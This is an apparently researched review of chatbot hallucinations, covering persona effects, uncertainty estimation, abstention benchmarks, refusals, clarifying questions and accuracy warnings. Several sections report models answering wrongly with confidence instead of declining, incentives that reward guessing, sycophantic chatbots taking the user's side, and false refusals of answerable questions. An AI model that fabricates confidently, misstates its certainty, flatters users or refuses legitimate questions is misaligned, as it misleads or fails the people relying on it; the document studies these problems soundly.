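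Thirty-eight of the 57 participants opened no source at all. Persona alone had no detectable effect on how many different links people opened, but people with the friendly assistant loaded source pages more often, counting repeat visits. The researchers describe this as a promising direction for design. However, the two groups did not differ detectably in how often they agreed with the assistant, how much they trusted it, how satisfied they were, or how accurately they answered three true-or-false questions.

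Even the finding on page loads is fragile. Four people loaded sources more than 20 times each, so a few heavy users could account for much of the difference. The statistical model assumes that the variance of these counts is about equal to their average, but here the variance was about 16 times the average, which makes chance differences look significant. The model also estimated 17 effects from only 57 people.

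People with low health literacy, who have difficulty finding and using health information, however, clicked on more links with the scientific assistant than with the friendly one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that they may have found its language hard to follow and looked for an explanation. Making a chatbot harder to understand would be a poor way to encourage people to check its answers, especially those who most need clear health information.

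The study also found that an expert manner, without better answers, did not make the assistant seem more competent. In a separate test of the two styles, people mostly described the scientific assistant as a health expert and seldom described the friendly one that way. But participants in the main experiment rated the two almost equally competent, at 11.4 and 11.5 out of 15.

A persona that is modest about its competence might make users more careful, but two studies that Degachi and colleagues cite suggest it could also make the chatbot seem less usable or competent. In one, people found a health chatbot less usable when it presented itself as a nursing student than as a nurse or a doctor. In the other, people were less likely to call an assistant competent when it referred to health professionals at a local hospital. Both findings concern people's impressions and don't show whether they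 rejected more false answers.

Degachi and colleagues also propose changing the persona during a conversation, with a warmer style when the system is confident and a colder, more scientific one when it isn't. Tone would then signal uncertainty, but users would have to learn what each tone meant. The system would also deliver its confident errors, such as Linda's 72%, in the warmer style.

### The case for warmth

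Warmth has benefits that counting accepted errors doesn't measure. For example, someone who is grieving may need kindness more than a correction. Kadambi and colleagues found that raising a chatbot's warmth from minimal to medium increased its perceived usefulness by about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. Warm training also made two of the three models that Shi and colleagues tested much better at emotional support, as scored by GPT-4o.

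Some people say they would accept errors from a chatbot that is human-like, conversational or easy to use. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, surveyed 173 people in the United States, of whom 113 used both ChatGPT and Google daily and 60 used only Google daily. They asked whether respondents would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, "despite incorrect or misleading information". On a five-point scale, daily users of both averaged 3.5 and daily users of Google alone averaged 2.7. Answers were similar when the stated advantage was conversation. When it was ease of use, the two groups averaged 3.5 and 2.4.

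The survey can't show that a human-like manner caused anyone to accept an error. Daily users may like ChatGPT because it has been useful to them, and agreeing with a general statement about misleading information has no consequences for them. People who accept a fabricated answer usually don't know that they are giving up accuracy for a human-like manner.

*The Decision to Verify* found no sign that a warm chatbot encouraged follow-up questions, since people using it were no more likely to write to it than people using a neutral one. Asking again could help people catch mistakes. Participants were more accurate on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than they usually did.

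Designers may not have to choose one tone for everything. Shi and colleagues also told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones. Of the eight sets of instructions they tried, this one gave the best trivia score, and the mathematics score stayed within about one point of the score under plain instructions. But the model sometimes took the instruction to avoid unnecessary warmth too far and gave weaker emotional support.

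## Models that recognise what they do not know and decline to answer

A chatbot that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong protects even users who never check its answers, whatever its tone, because the false answers never reach them. To do this, it must estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong and act on that estimate. Current models often fail to act on it.

### Estimating the chance of an error

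*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between types of methods for estimating the chance of an error. White-box methods use the model's internal probabilities, black-box methods use only its output, and other methods ask a model to judge an answer.

Using the internal probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes one for every fragment of text it writes. If it gives a low probability to the year in "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969", other years were serious candidates. But the probability of a whole sentence also falls when there are many ways to word it. "He was born in 1969" and "His birth year is 1969" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. A high probability doesn't guarantee that a sentence is true either, since the model can also give a popular misconception a high probability.

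A developer can instead ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100%. Kirichenko and colleagues cite evidence that, with the right prompt, larger models give better estimates of whether they are correct. They also cite several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or failed to carry over to new kinds of question. The model generates the number the same way as the answer, so the number can be just as unfounded.

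Another option is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing, although any one of these answers looks like a fact on its own.

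Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, turns this disagreement into a number. The software samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, then:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose the software samples ten answers. The entropy is 0 if they all have the same meaning and about 2.30 if they all have different meanings. If nine have one meaning and one has another, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. If the answers split by meaning into groups of four, three and three, it is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 1.09. If the developer sets the cutoff at 0.7, the software would show the user an answer for the first split and decline for the second.

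Semantic entropy measures disagreement among a model's answers, so it misses an error that the model makes every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It always replied 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. Two groups of answers can't produce an entropy above 0.69, whatever the split, so all ten would pass a cutoff of 0.7. Linda's reply might pass too, because ten searches of the same survey could easily all return the 72%.

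*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a low-compute version of the sampling method on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system declined to answer. The table gives the results without and with this check. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated here from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or two.

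| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, but it also removed 7 to 13 right answers per 100 questions. It removed only a third of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined often. In the remaining errors, the model either made the same mistake twice or wrongly judged two different answers to be the same.

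### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

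expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the share of answers in each group, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

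Training can make a model's calibration worse. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after the prediction phase of training, but less well after reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards preferred outputs. The confidence that models state can be much further from their accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, most models had a calibration error above 70% in mid-2025. All the models scored below 30%, so those with errors that large were highly confident in answers that were mostly wrong.

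A system with low calibration error can still fabricate often. The 2026 paper gives the example of a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence, which has a calibration error of zero. Its users would see only false answers, and some would ignore the confidence figure. For this reason, the researchers often prefer withholding a doubtful answer to showing it with a low score.

### Why models learn to guess

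Kalai and colleagues (2025) trace fabricated answers to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text. A model that produced only true statements could also sort true statements from false ones, because it would give the false ones low probabilities. Where such sorting is impossible, errors are unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's output error rate is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, provided that false statements greatly outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities match its training text in a limited sense.

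Birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern predicts them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. This reasoning draws on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. It explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong but often invent details about obscure people.

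None of this makes fabrication inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate. Later training could teach a model to decline in the same way, and the second half of the argument is about why it often doesn't.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing fabricated details. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, so they favour models that guess.

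On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini apparently had at least as much knowledge as o4-mini, and its accuracy had been lower because it declined more questions.

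The argument doesn't establish how much fabrication this incentive causes, but Kirichenko and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The models generally became better at declining unanswerable questions after training on example conversations and then on preferences between pairs of replies. They became worse in the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, mostly in mathematics and instruction following. This fits the argument, although training on a narrow range of solvable problems could also have led the models to treat every question as answerable.

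### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect to gain from answering only if:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > *t*(1 − *p*). The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9 points. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but the 2026 version has the correct figure. Ordinary grading has a threshold of zero.

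How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Inventing an acronym's meaning does little harm, but a wrong figure for an elevator's passenger limit could be dangerous. Since a test can't anticipate every use, Kalai and colleagues suggest trying several penalties for wrong answers and checking whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises.

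They did this with the four models in the earlier table, and all four declined more often at higher thresholds. With a penalty of 1 point per error, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 points per 100 questions and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, with smaller gains for the others. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models still answered too often and scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

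The two-answer check lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring, which would discourage developers from adopting it, but raised every model's score under stated rules. This supports the proposal to change the tests, but nobody trained a model on the new scoring to see whether it fabricated less. The researchers also acknowledge that real users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so a model that declines appropriately when given a threshold might still guess when nobody mentions one.

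### How often models decline when they should

Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench, the collection of unanswerable questions described earlier, to test 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined, which ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on one set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters declined about as well, on average, as the version with 8 billion.

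Two models trained to reason at length before answering declined 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. Giving one of them more room to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions but either left its ability to decline unchanged or made it worse. The reasoning text often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem can be solved, but the models fail to decline when it can't. Their failure to decline therefore seems to result in large part from not acting on uncertainty, rather than not detecting it.

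OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 fabricates significantly less than its predecessors, especially when it reasons. This could be because it declines to answer more often or because it gets more answers right.

A prompt describing the situations in which the model shouldn't answer improved recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, without causing many more inappropriate refusals. But the benchmark also counts a reply as declining if it adds a caveat or answers only part of the question, so a persona that admitted having no data and then gave a misleading answer could count as a success. Another language model scored the replies and agreed with human judgements 88% of the time.

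A model can also decline too often. *HalluLens* (2025) tests models on questions drawn from Wikipedia and separates false refusals, where the model declines an answerable question, from wrong answers among the questions it attempts. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one of the *HalluLens* tasks, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rate of wrong answers when it answered, but it declined 56.77% of the answerable questions. The word "false" is a little harsh, because the measure includes refusals where the model would have answered wrongly and was better off declining.

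Some of the strongest models rarely decline to answer. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 got 57% of questions right in spring 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. That was the highest accuracy any model had reached on the test. But its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining, was nearly nine in ten. In every 100 questions, that works out at 57 right answers, roughly 38 wrong ones and about 5 refusals. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, so later models may decline more often.

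These rates depend heavily on the questions. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain hard questions about obscure facts, while ordinary users ask many easier ones, so the rates don't measure how often a chatbot fabricates answers in everyday use. They do show that a model can answer more questions correctly than other models and still rarely decline to answer the rest.

### What developers ask of their models

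OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its assistants should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, citing the December 2025 version, call this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. Any confidence threshold for answering between 0 and 100% is consistent with the ranking, so a model could follow it and still guess whenever it had a 5% chance of being right.

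Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant, and avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. A chatbot that declined questions it could answer well would also fall short of this standard. The constitution doesn't set a numerical confidence threshold.

A written rule has an effect only if training makes the model follow it. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 answered about 44% of the questions incorrectly and declined only about 7%, which seems inconsistent with preferring no answer to a wrong one. GPT-5 came out before the December 2025 version of the Model Spec, so this result doesn't test that version.

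### How users rate refusals

Developers also have a commercial reason to hesitate, because people dislike being refused. Nahar and colleagues measured this with 599 people in the United States. They chose 36 questions on subjects such as law, health and finance, and used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a true and a fabricated answer to each. For example, one question was whether US lawyers can lie for their clients. The true answer was no, and the fabricated one was that they may exaggerate details if it helps the case.

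Each participant saw 18 questions, each with one reply, which appeared as if the AI were typing it. The researchers divided participants into five groups. One group got no refusals, two groups got 2, and two groups got 4. In each pair, one group was told only that the AI could not answer, while the other was also told the reason, which was either too little relevant information or conflicting information. In every group, half of the remaining replies were true and half were fabricated. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5.

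| Refusals among 18 replies | True answers | Fabricated answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | n/a |
| 2, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 2, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 4, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 4, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every group that got refusals, people were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with fabricated ones and least satisfied with refusals. On average, they rated the accuracy of fabricated answers at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for true ones. A rating of 3.1 is just above the middle of the scale, so participants had some doubts about the fabricated answers but generally didn't recognise them as false. The results therefore don't show that people would choose an answer they knew to be wrong over no answer.

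Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals clearly more when they were rare (from 1.23 to 1.91) than when they were frequent (from 1.24 to 1.41, an increase that could be due to chance). This may be because people who got four refusals saw each of the two stock reasons twice, which could have made the reasons sound like excuses. Even when refusals were rare and explained, average satisfaction across all 18 replies was slightly lower than with no refusals (3.21 compared with 3.38).

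After the task, participants rated the AI on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it again. The combined score did not differ detectably between the five groups. People with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a strong preference for definite answers over ambiguity, were an exception. They rated the system that never refused about 0.4 points higher than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from fabricated ones.

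Nahar and colleagues also tested whether people find an AI's answers more credible when it sometimes admits ignorance. Participants didn't seem to, as they rated answers as equally accurate whether or not the system ever refused. In this experiment they were right not to trust them more, because half of the answers were fabricated in every group. The result doesn't show whether people would notice if declining did make a system's other answers more reliable.

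All 36 questions had known answers, so every refusal was a false refusal, and participants may have sensed this. People may well be more forgiving of a refusal when the question has no answer, but the experiment didn't include any such questions.

Most importantly, satisfaction with an answer doesn't measure whether people accept it. Participants didn't have to act on the answers or decide whether to believe them, and someone can be dissatisfied with "I'm unable to answer" and still draw the right conclusion. Nearly everyone whose persona said only that the survey had no data then answered correctly.

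### Training on user ratings

The ratings matter beyond customer satisfaction because developers train models on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the second model picks up people's preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. Nahar and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. A rater may suspect that "State College" is wrong but still prefer it to a refusal, and that preference trains the chatbot to guess.

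Their satisfaction ratings suggest how strong this pressure could be. Suppose a developer used the ratings from the group with two unexplained refusals directly as rewards, scaled so that a refusal earns 0 and a true answer earns 1. A fabricated answer would then earn about 0.7, or about 0.6 with an explained refusal. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, a wrong answer earns 0, the same as declining. Satisfaction ratings would therefore encourage guessing even more than the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because a model would gain by answering even with no chance of being right.

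But developers can train for targets other than satisfaction, by asking raters to check facts first, rewarding correct refusals separately or deducting points for errors. In practice, preference training doesn't always encourage guessing. Tülu 3 generally became better at declining during preference training, and Kalai and colleagues note that training on human feedback has reduced some kinds of false answer, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The outcome depends on who gives the ratings, what they know and what they are told to value.

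Nahar and colleagues recommend measuring correctness, the appropriateness of refusals and user satisfaction separately. They argue that user dissatisfaction alone doesn't justify making a system refuse less often, particularly in medicine or law. Their results suggest that the commercial cost of refusing may be smaller than the ratings of individual replies imply, since refusing up to 4 of 18 questions did not detectably change people's overall opinion of the system. It is unclear whether this would hold over months of use.

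### Asking the user a question instead

When a system lacks a detail that the user could supply, it should ask for it rather than guess or refuse. For example, if an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog, the system should ask how much the dog weighs.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that such questions also have a downside. They had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone got one good recommendation and two that broke a requirement stated in the task, such as having the lock installed within a week.

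People who had answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted recommendations unchanged, including the faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

People were more likely to accept an error when it concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install a lock themselves, respect that preference and still miss a one-week deadline. Seeing their preference respected may have led people to assume the assistant had handled the rest of that part correctly.

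The assistant's questions also led to recommendations that suited people's preferences better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of getting a more personal answer. Real assistants that ask questions also combine the two. In addition, participants could catch the errors by rereading the task. In a pilot study with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the linked sources. People might therefore miss fabricated facts even more often.

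A clarifying question also helps only if the user's reply could supply the missing information. Linda could have asked whether the user meant posts on Facebook or LinkedIn, but no reply would have added the missing item to the survey. The exchange might even have made her eventual answer more convincing, because the user would have felt understood.

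## General warnings that the AI can make mistakes

When a chatbot answers a question it should have declined, a standing notice may be the only safeguard on the screen. The line "AI can make mistakes" appears at the bottom of the chat window whether the reply above it is a sound recipe or a fabricated figure such as Linda's 72%. It is a general warning rather than an uncertainty signal because it describes the system and not the individual answer, so a user who reads it still doesn't know which replies to doubt.

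*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (November 2026) treats a general warning as the usual format in general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Some chatbots don't use this format. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that Grok's warning is in its terms of service, not on the screen where people type.

### Arguments for and against a standing notice

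A general warning is easy to add and always true. It doesn't depend on the model estimating its own confidence, so it appears even when the model repeats the same error every time. It might also prompt people to use what they already know, as paying them for accuracy did in the film experiments.

Critics expect users to stop noticing a warning that never changes. Those who do notice it may become warier of every answer, including the correct ones. The warning also leaves users to find errors themselves, which they often have no way to do. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the company posting the warning also advertises the system as reliable, which works against the doubt the warning is meant to raise.

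### An early test in which the warning helped

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for general warnings, and some of the earliest. The researchers showed 419 people in the United States a series of questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Each question had a true answer, one with a minor fabrication and one with a major fabrication. For a question about the sun's colour when viewed from space, the true answer was white, the minor fabrication was "a pale violet hue", and the major one was a brilliant neon green that space agencies had kept secret.

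Each participant saw 18 questions, with six answers of each kind in random order. They could click like, dislike or share, and then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. About half saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." The researchers based this warning on ChatGPT's notice from September 2023. The likes, dislikes and shares in the table are averages across both groups.

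| Answer | Accuracy rating, no warning | Accuracy rating, warning | Liked | Disliked | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | 71% | 10% | 15% |
| Minor fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 | 52% | 28% | 12% |
| Major fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 | 34% | 48% | 11% |

Warning people that the answers might be wrong raised the share of minor fabrications they caught from 25% to 32%, and the share of major ones from 48% to 57%. People who had just read the warning still missed about two-thirds of the minor fabrications.

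The warning also raised the share of answers that people disliked from 27% to 31%, because they disliked more of the fabrications. It had no detectable effect on liking or sharing. Participants shared few answers of any kind, and shared minor and major fabrications about equally often.

The ratings of true answers didn't fall, which is unusual. The published test statistics make a drop of more than about 0.1 points unlikely. Unlike the warning in the earlier invented example, this one seems to have made people slightly better at telling true answers from false ones.

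The notice was identical for every answer, so it may have worked by prompting people to check each answer against what they knew. When asked why they had judged answers to be fabricated, 71% mentioned claims that nobody could verify, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. Such checking would explain why the neon sun was easier to catch than the violet one. It would also mean that the warning does little to help people catch replies like Linda's, which has no logical error and doesn't contradict common sense.

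The experiment's conditions also favoured the warning. Two-thirds of the answers were false, some absurdly so, which showed participants that the warning was worth heeding. The form asked them to rate the accuracy of every answer, which ordinary chatbot users are not asked to do. Most answers that ordinary users see are correct, so the warning usually looks irrelevant to them.

### Medical students and a disagreeing chatbot

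*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested a newer wording, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". The researchers gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT explained why the other was correct, and the student could switch. Only some students saw the warning, which was displayed prominently with the feedback.

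Students switched 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). The experiment does not rule out that the warning roughly halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them, which would mean a switching rate with the warning of anywhere from about 8% to 32%.

The study could therefore easily have missed a modest effect, so the title "Warnings fail" overstates its null result. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the warning reduced the odds of missing a fabrication by a little under 30%. An effect of that size on switching lies well inside the medical students' interval, and detecting it reliably with the same design would take around 12 times as many students, or more than 2,000.

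The students also relied little on the advice to begin with, giving it about half the weight that people gave to advisers in earlier research. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with the students was already so low that a warning couldn't lower it much further. The researchers had written each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others (*p* = 0.059). The difference could be due to more careful thinking or to chance.

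Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Their table of 18 studies includes this one, as well as Spearing and colleagues' work on advance warnings and Bo and colleagues' comparison of a disclaimer with other designs, both covered in later sections. It omits *Fakes of Varying Shades*, the test with the most favourable results. The effects do seem mixed, but the evidence is a little better than their review suggests.

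### More explicit wording

A blunter warning might work better if the usual notice is too vague. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. One group saw no banner, while the other three saw one above the chat throughout. The second group saw "This chatbot is AI, not human", and the third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth saw that warning plus a statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

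The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot but didn't detectably change how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence.

The explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by an estimated 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by nearly as much, 0.08 or 0.09, although only the first effect is statistically significant. The results are also compatible with a reduction in that belief of up to 0.2 standard deviations, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The evidence is firmer on making amends, where the longest warning had almost exactly zero effect.

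Flattery may be harder to discount than a false fact because people want to believe it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a warning about fabricated answers would work better, and the researchers leave that question open.

Even a warning that describes the specific error can fail to change behaviour. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which writers decided whether to edit paragraphs that an AI had written for them. Some writers saw a disclaimer, such as one saying that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw no disclaimer edited 23.1% of the paragraphs, and none of the disclaimers reliably changed that rate. The study concludes that people probably didn't accept the text because they were unaware of the problem. They may have noticed the distortions and thought the clearer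 prose was worth it.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* tested the most extensive replacement for the one-line notice. Its 500 US participants looked at five health conversations with a chatbot. For 116 of them, the only warning was the usual line at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first went through a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. They had to wait five seconds on each card, then rate its importance.

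Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual notice and 2.73 after the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI in general. Adding cards on how language models work made no clear difference. The cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without.

The cards may have made people more wary of chatbots for some uses than for others. After reading them, people leaned more towards ordinary web search over a chatbot for medical questions and for help in managing a condition or impairment, but their preference for a chatbot as a companion when lonely hardly changed. This difference is reasonable, since a false fact matters more in a medical answer than in a friendly chat. It may be an example of the category-based scepticism that Blanchard and colleagues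 found nobody had properly tested. But these comparisons were exploratory, and they measured how comfortable people felt with a tool, not whether they accepted a false answer from it.

The study had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the usual warning line has any effect. Few companies would make users view timed cards before every chat. The closest practical equivalent is a briefing before first use, like the untested one Kaate and colleagues recommend for AI personas.

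### Placement and repetition

There is little evidence on whether making the notice more prominent helps. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short texts on finance, health and AI. The disclaimer appeared in small type at the end, in bold at the end, in a banner at the top, or not at all. On a five-point scale, participants rated its influence on them at 3.23 for small type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and these differences could be due to chance.

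Participants who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them as moderate, at 3.12. The ratings are therefore not usable as a measure of influence, so the study provides little evidence about placement either way. Todkar also found that some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One said it made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information. If many users react this way, a notice could raise trust in all answers, including fabricated ones, but a few comments can't show how common the reaction is.

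Repetition may matter more than placement. People respond less and less to a warning they see repeatedly, an effect that computer security researchers call habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes work that measured the effect with brain scans. People who learn to ignore warnings in one program may also ignore them in another. Attention recovers after a break, and designers can slow the decline by repeatedly changing how a warning looks.

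Tests of AI warnings barely examine how a warning's effect declines with repetition. Participants in *Fakes of Varying Shades* saw the notice 18 times in about 16 minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day sees it more than 7,000 times a year, nearly always under an answer that is fine. The effect measured in a first session is therefore probably larger than the effect on a regular user. Changing the notice's colour every week might slow the decline, but users would still learn that it gives no information about the particular answer. Showing it only when the system had some reason to doubt the answer would solve that problem, and would turn it into an uncertainty signal.

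### Disclaimers in medical answers

A model can also put a disclaimer in the reply itself, such as "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice". These disclaimers have become much rarer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025, three times each. The average share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

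The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2024 figure depends heavily on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. Still, there is also a clear decline within companies. GPT-4 included a disclaimer in 16.5% of answers and GPT-4.5 in none.

The researchers report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, included disclaimers with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average of the four models is about 10%.

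Even when disclaimers were common, they didn't appear where users most needed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. When models interpreted images, they included disclaimers more often if the image showed something serious, so these disclaimers carried a little information about the case. Models that read images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers.

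In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) collected 908 answers to real patients' questions from four models in July 2025. In 97% of them, the model advised seeing a medical professional, and the advice was more pressing when the symptoms were more urgent. This result looks much more reassuring than the earlier one from Sharma and colleagues because they deliberately excluded such advice from their count. Both results can be true, since a model can stop describing its own limits and still send people to the doctor.

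"See a doctor if the pain gets worse" is advice about the illness, and a reader can follow it while believing everything else in the answer. The missing disclaimer is more relevant to catching a fabricated dose, though no experiment has shown that it worked when answers included it.

Both teams accessed the models through APIs, so neither count includes the standing notices on chatbot websites. Neither count covers models released after July 2025.

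### What the law requires

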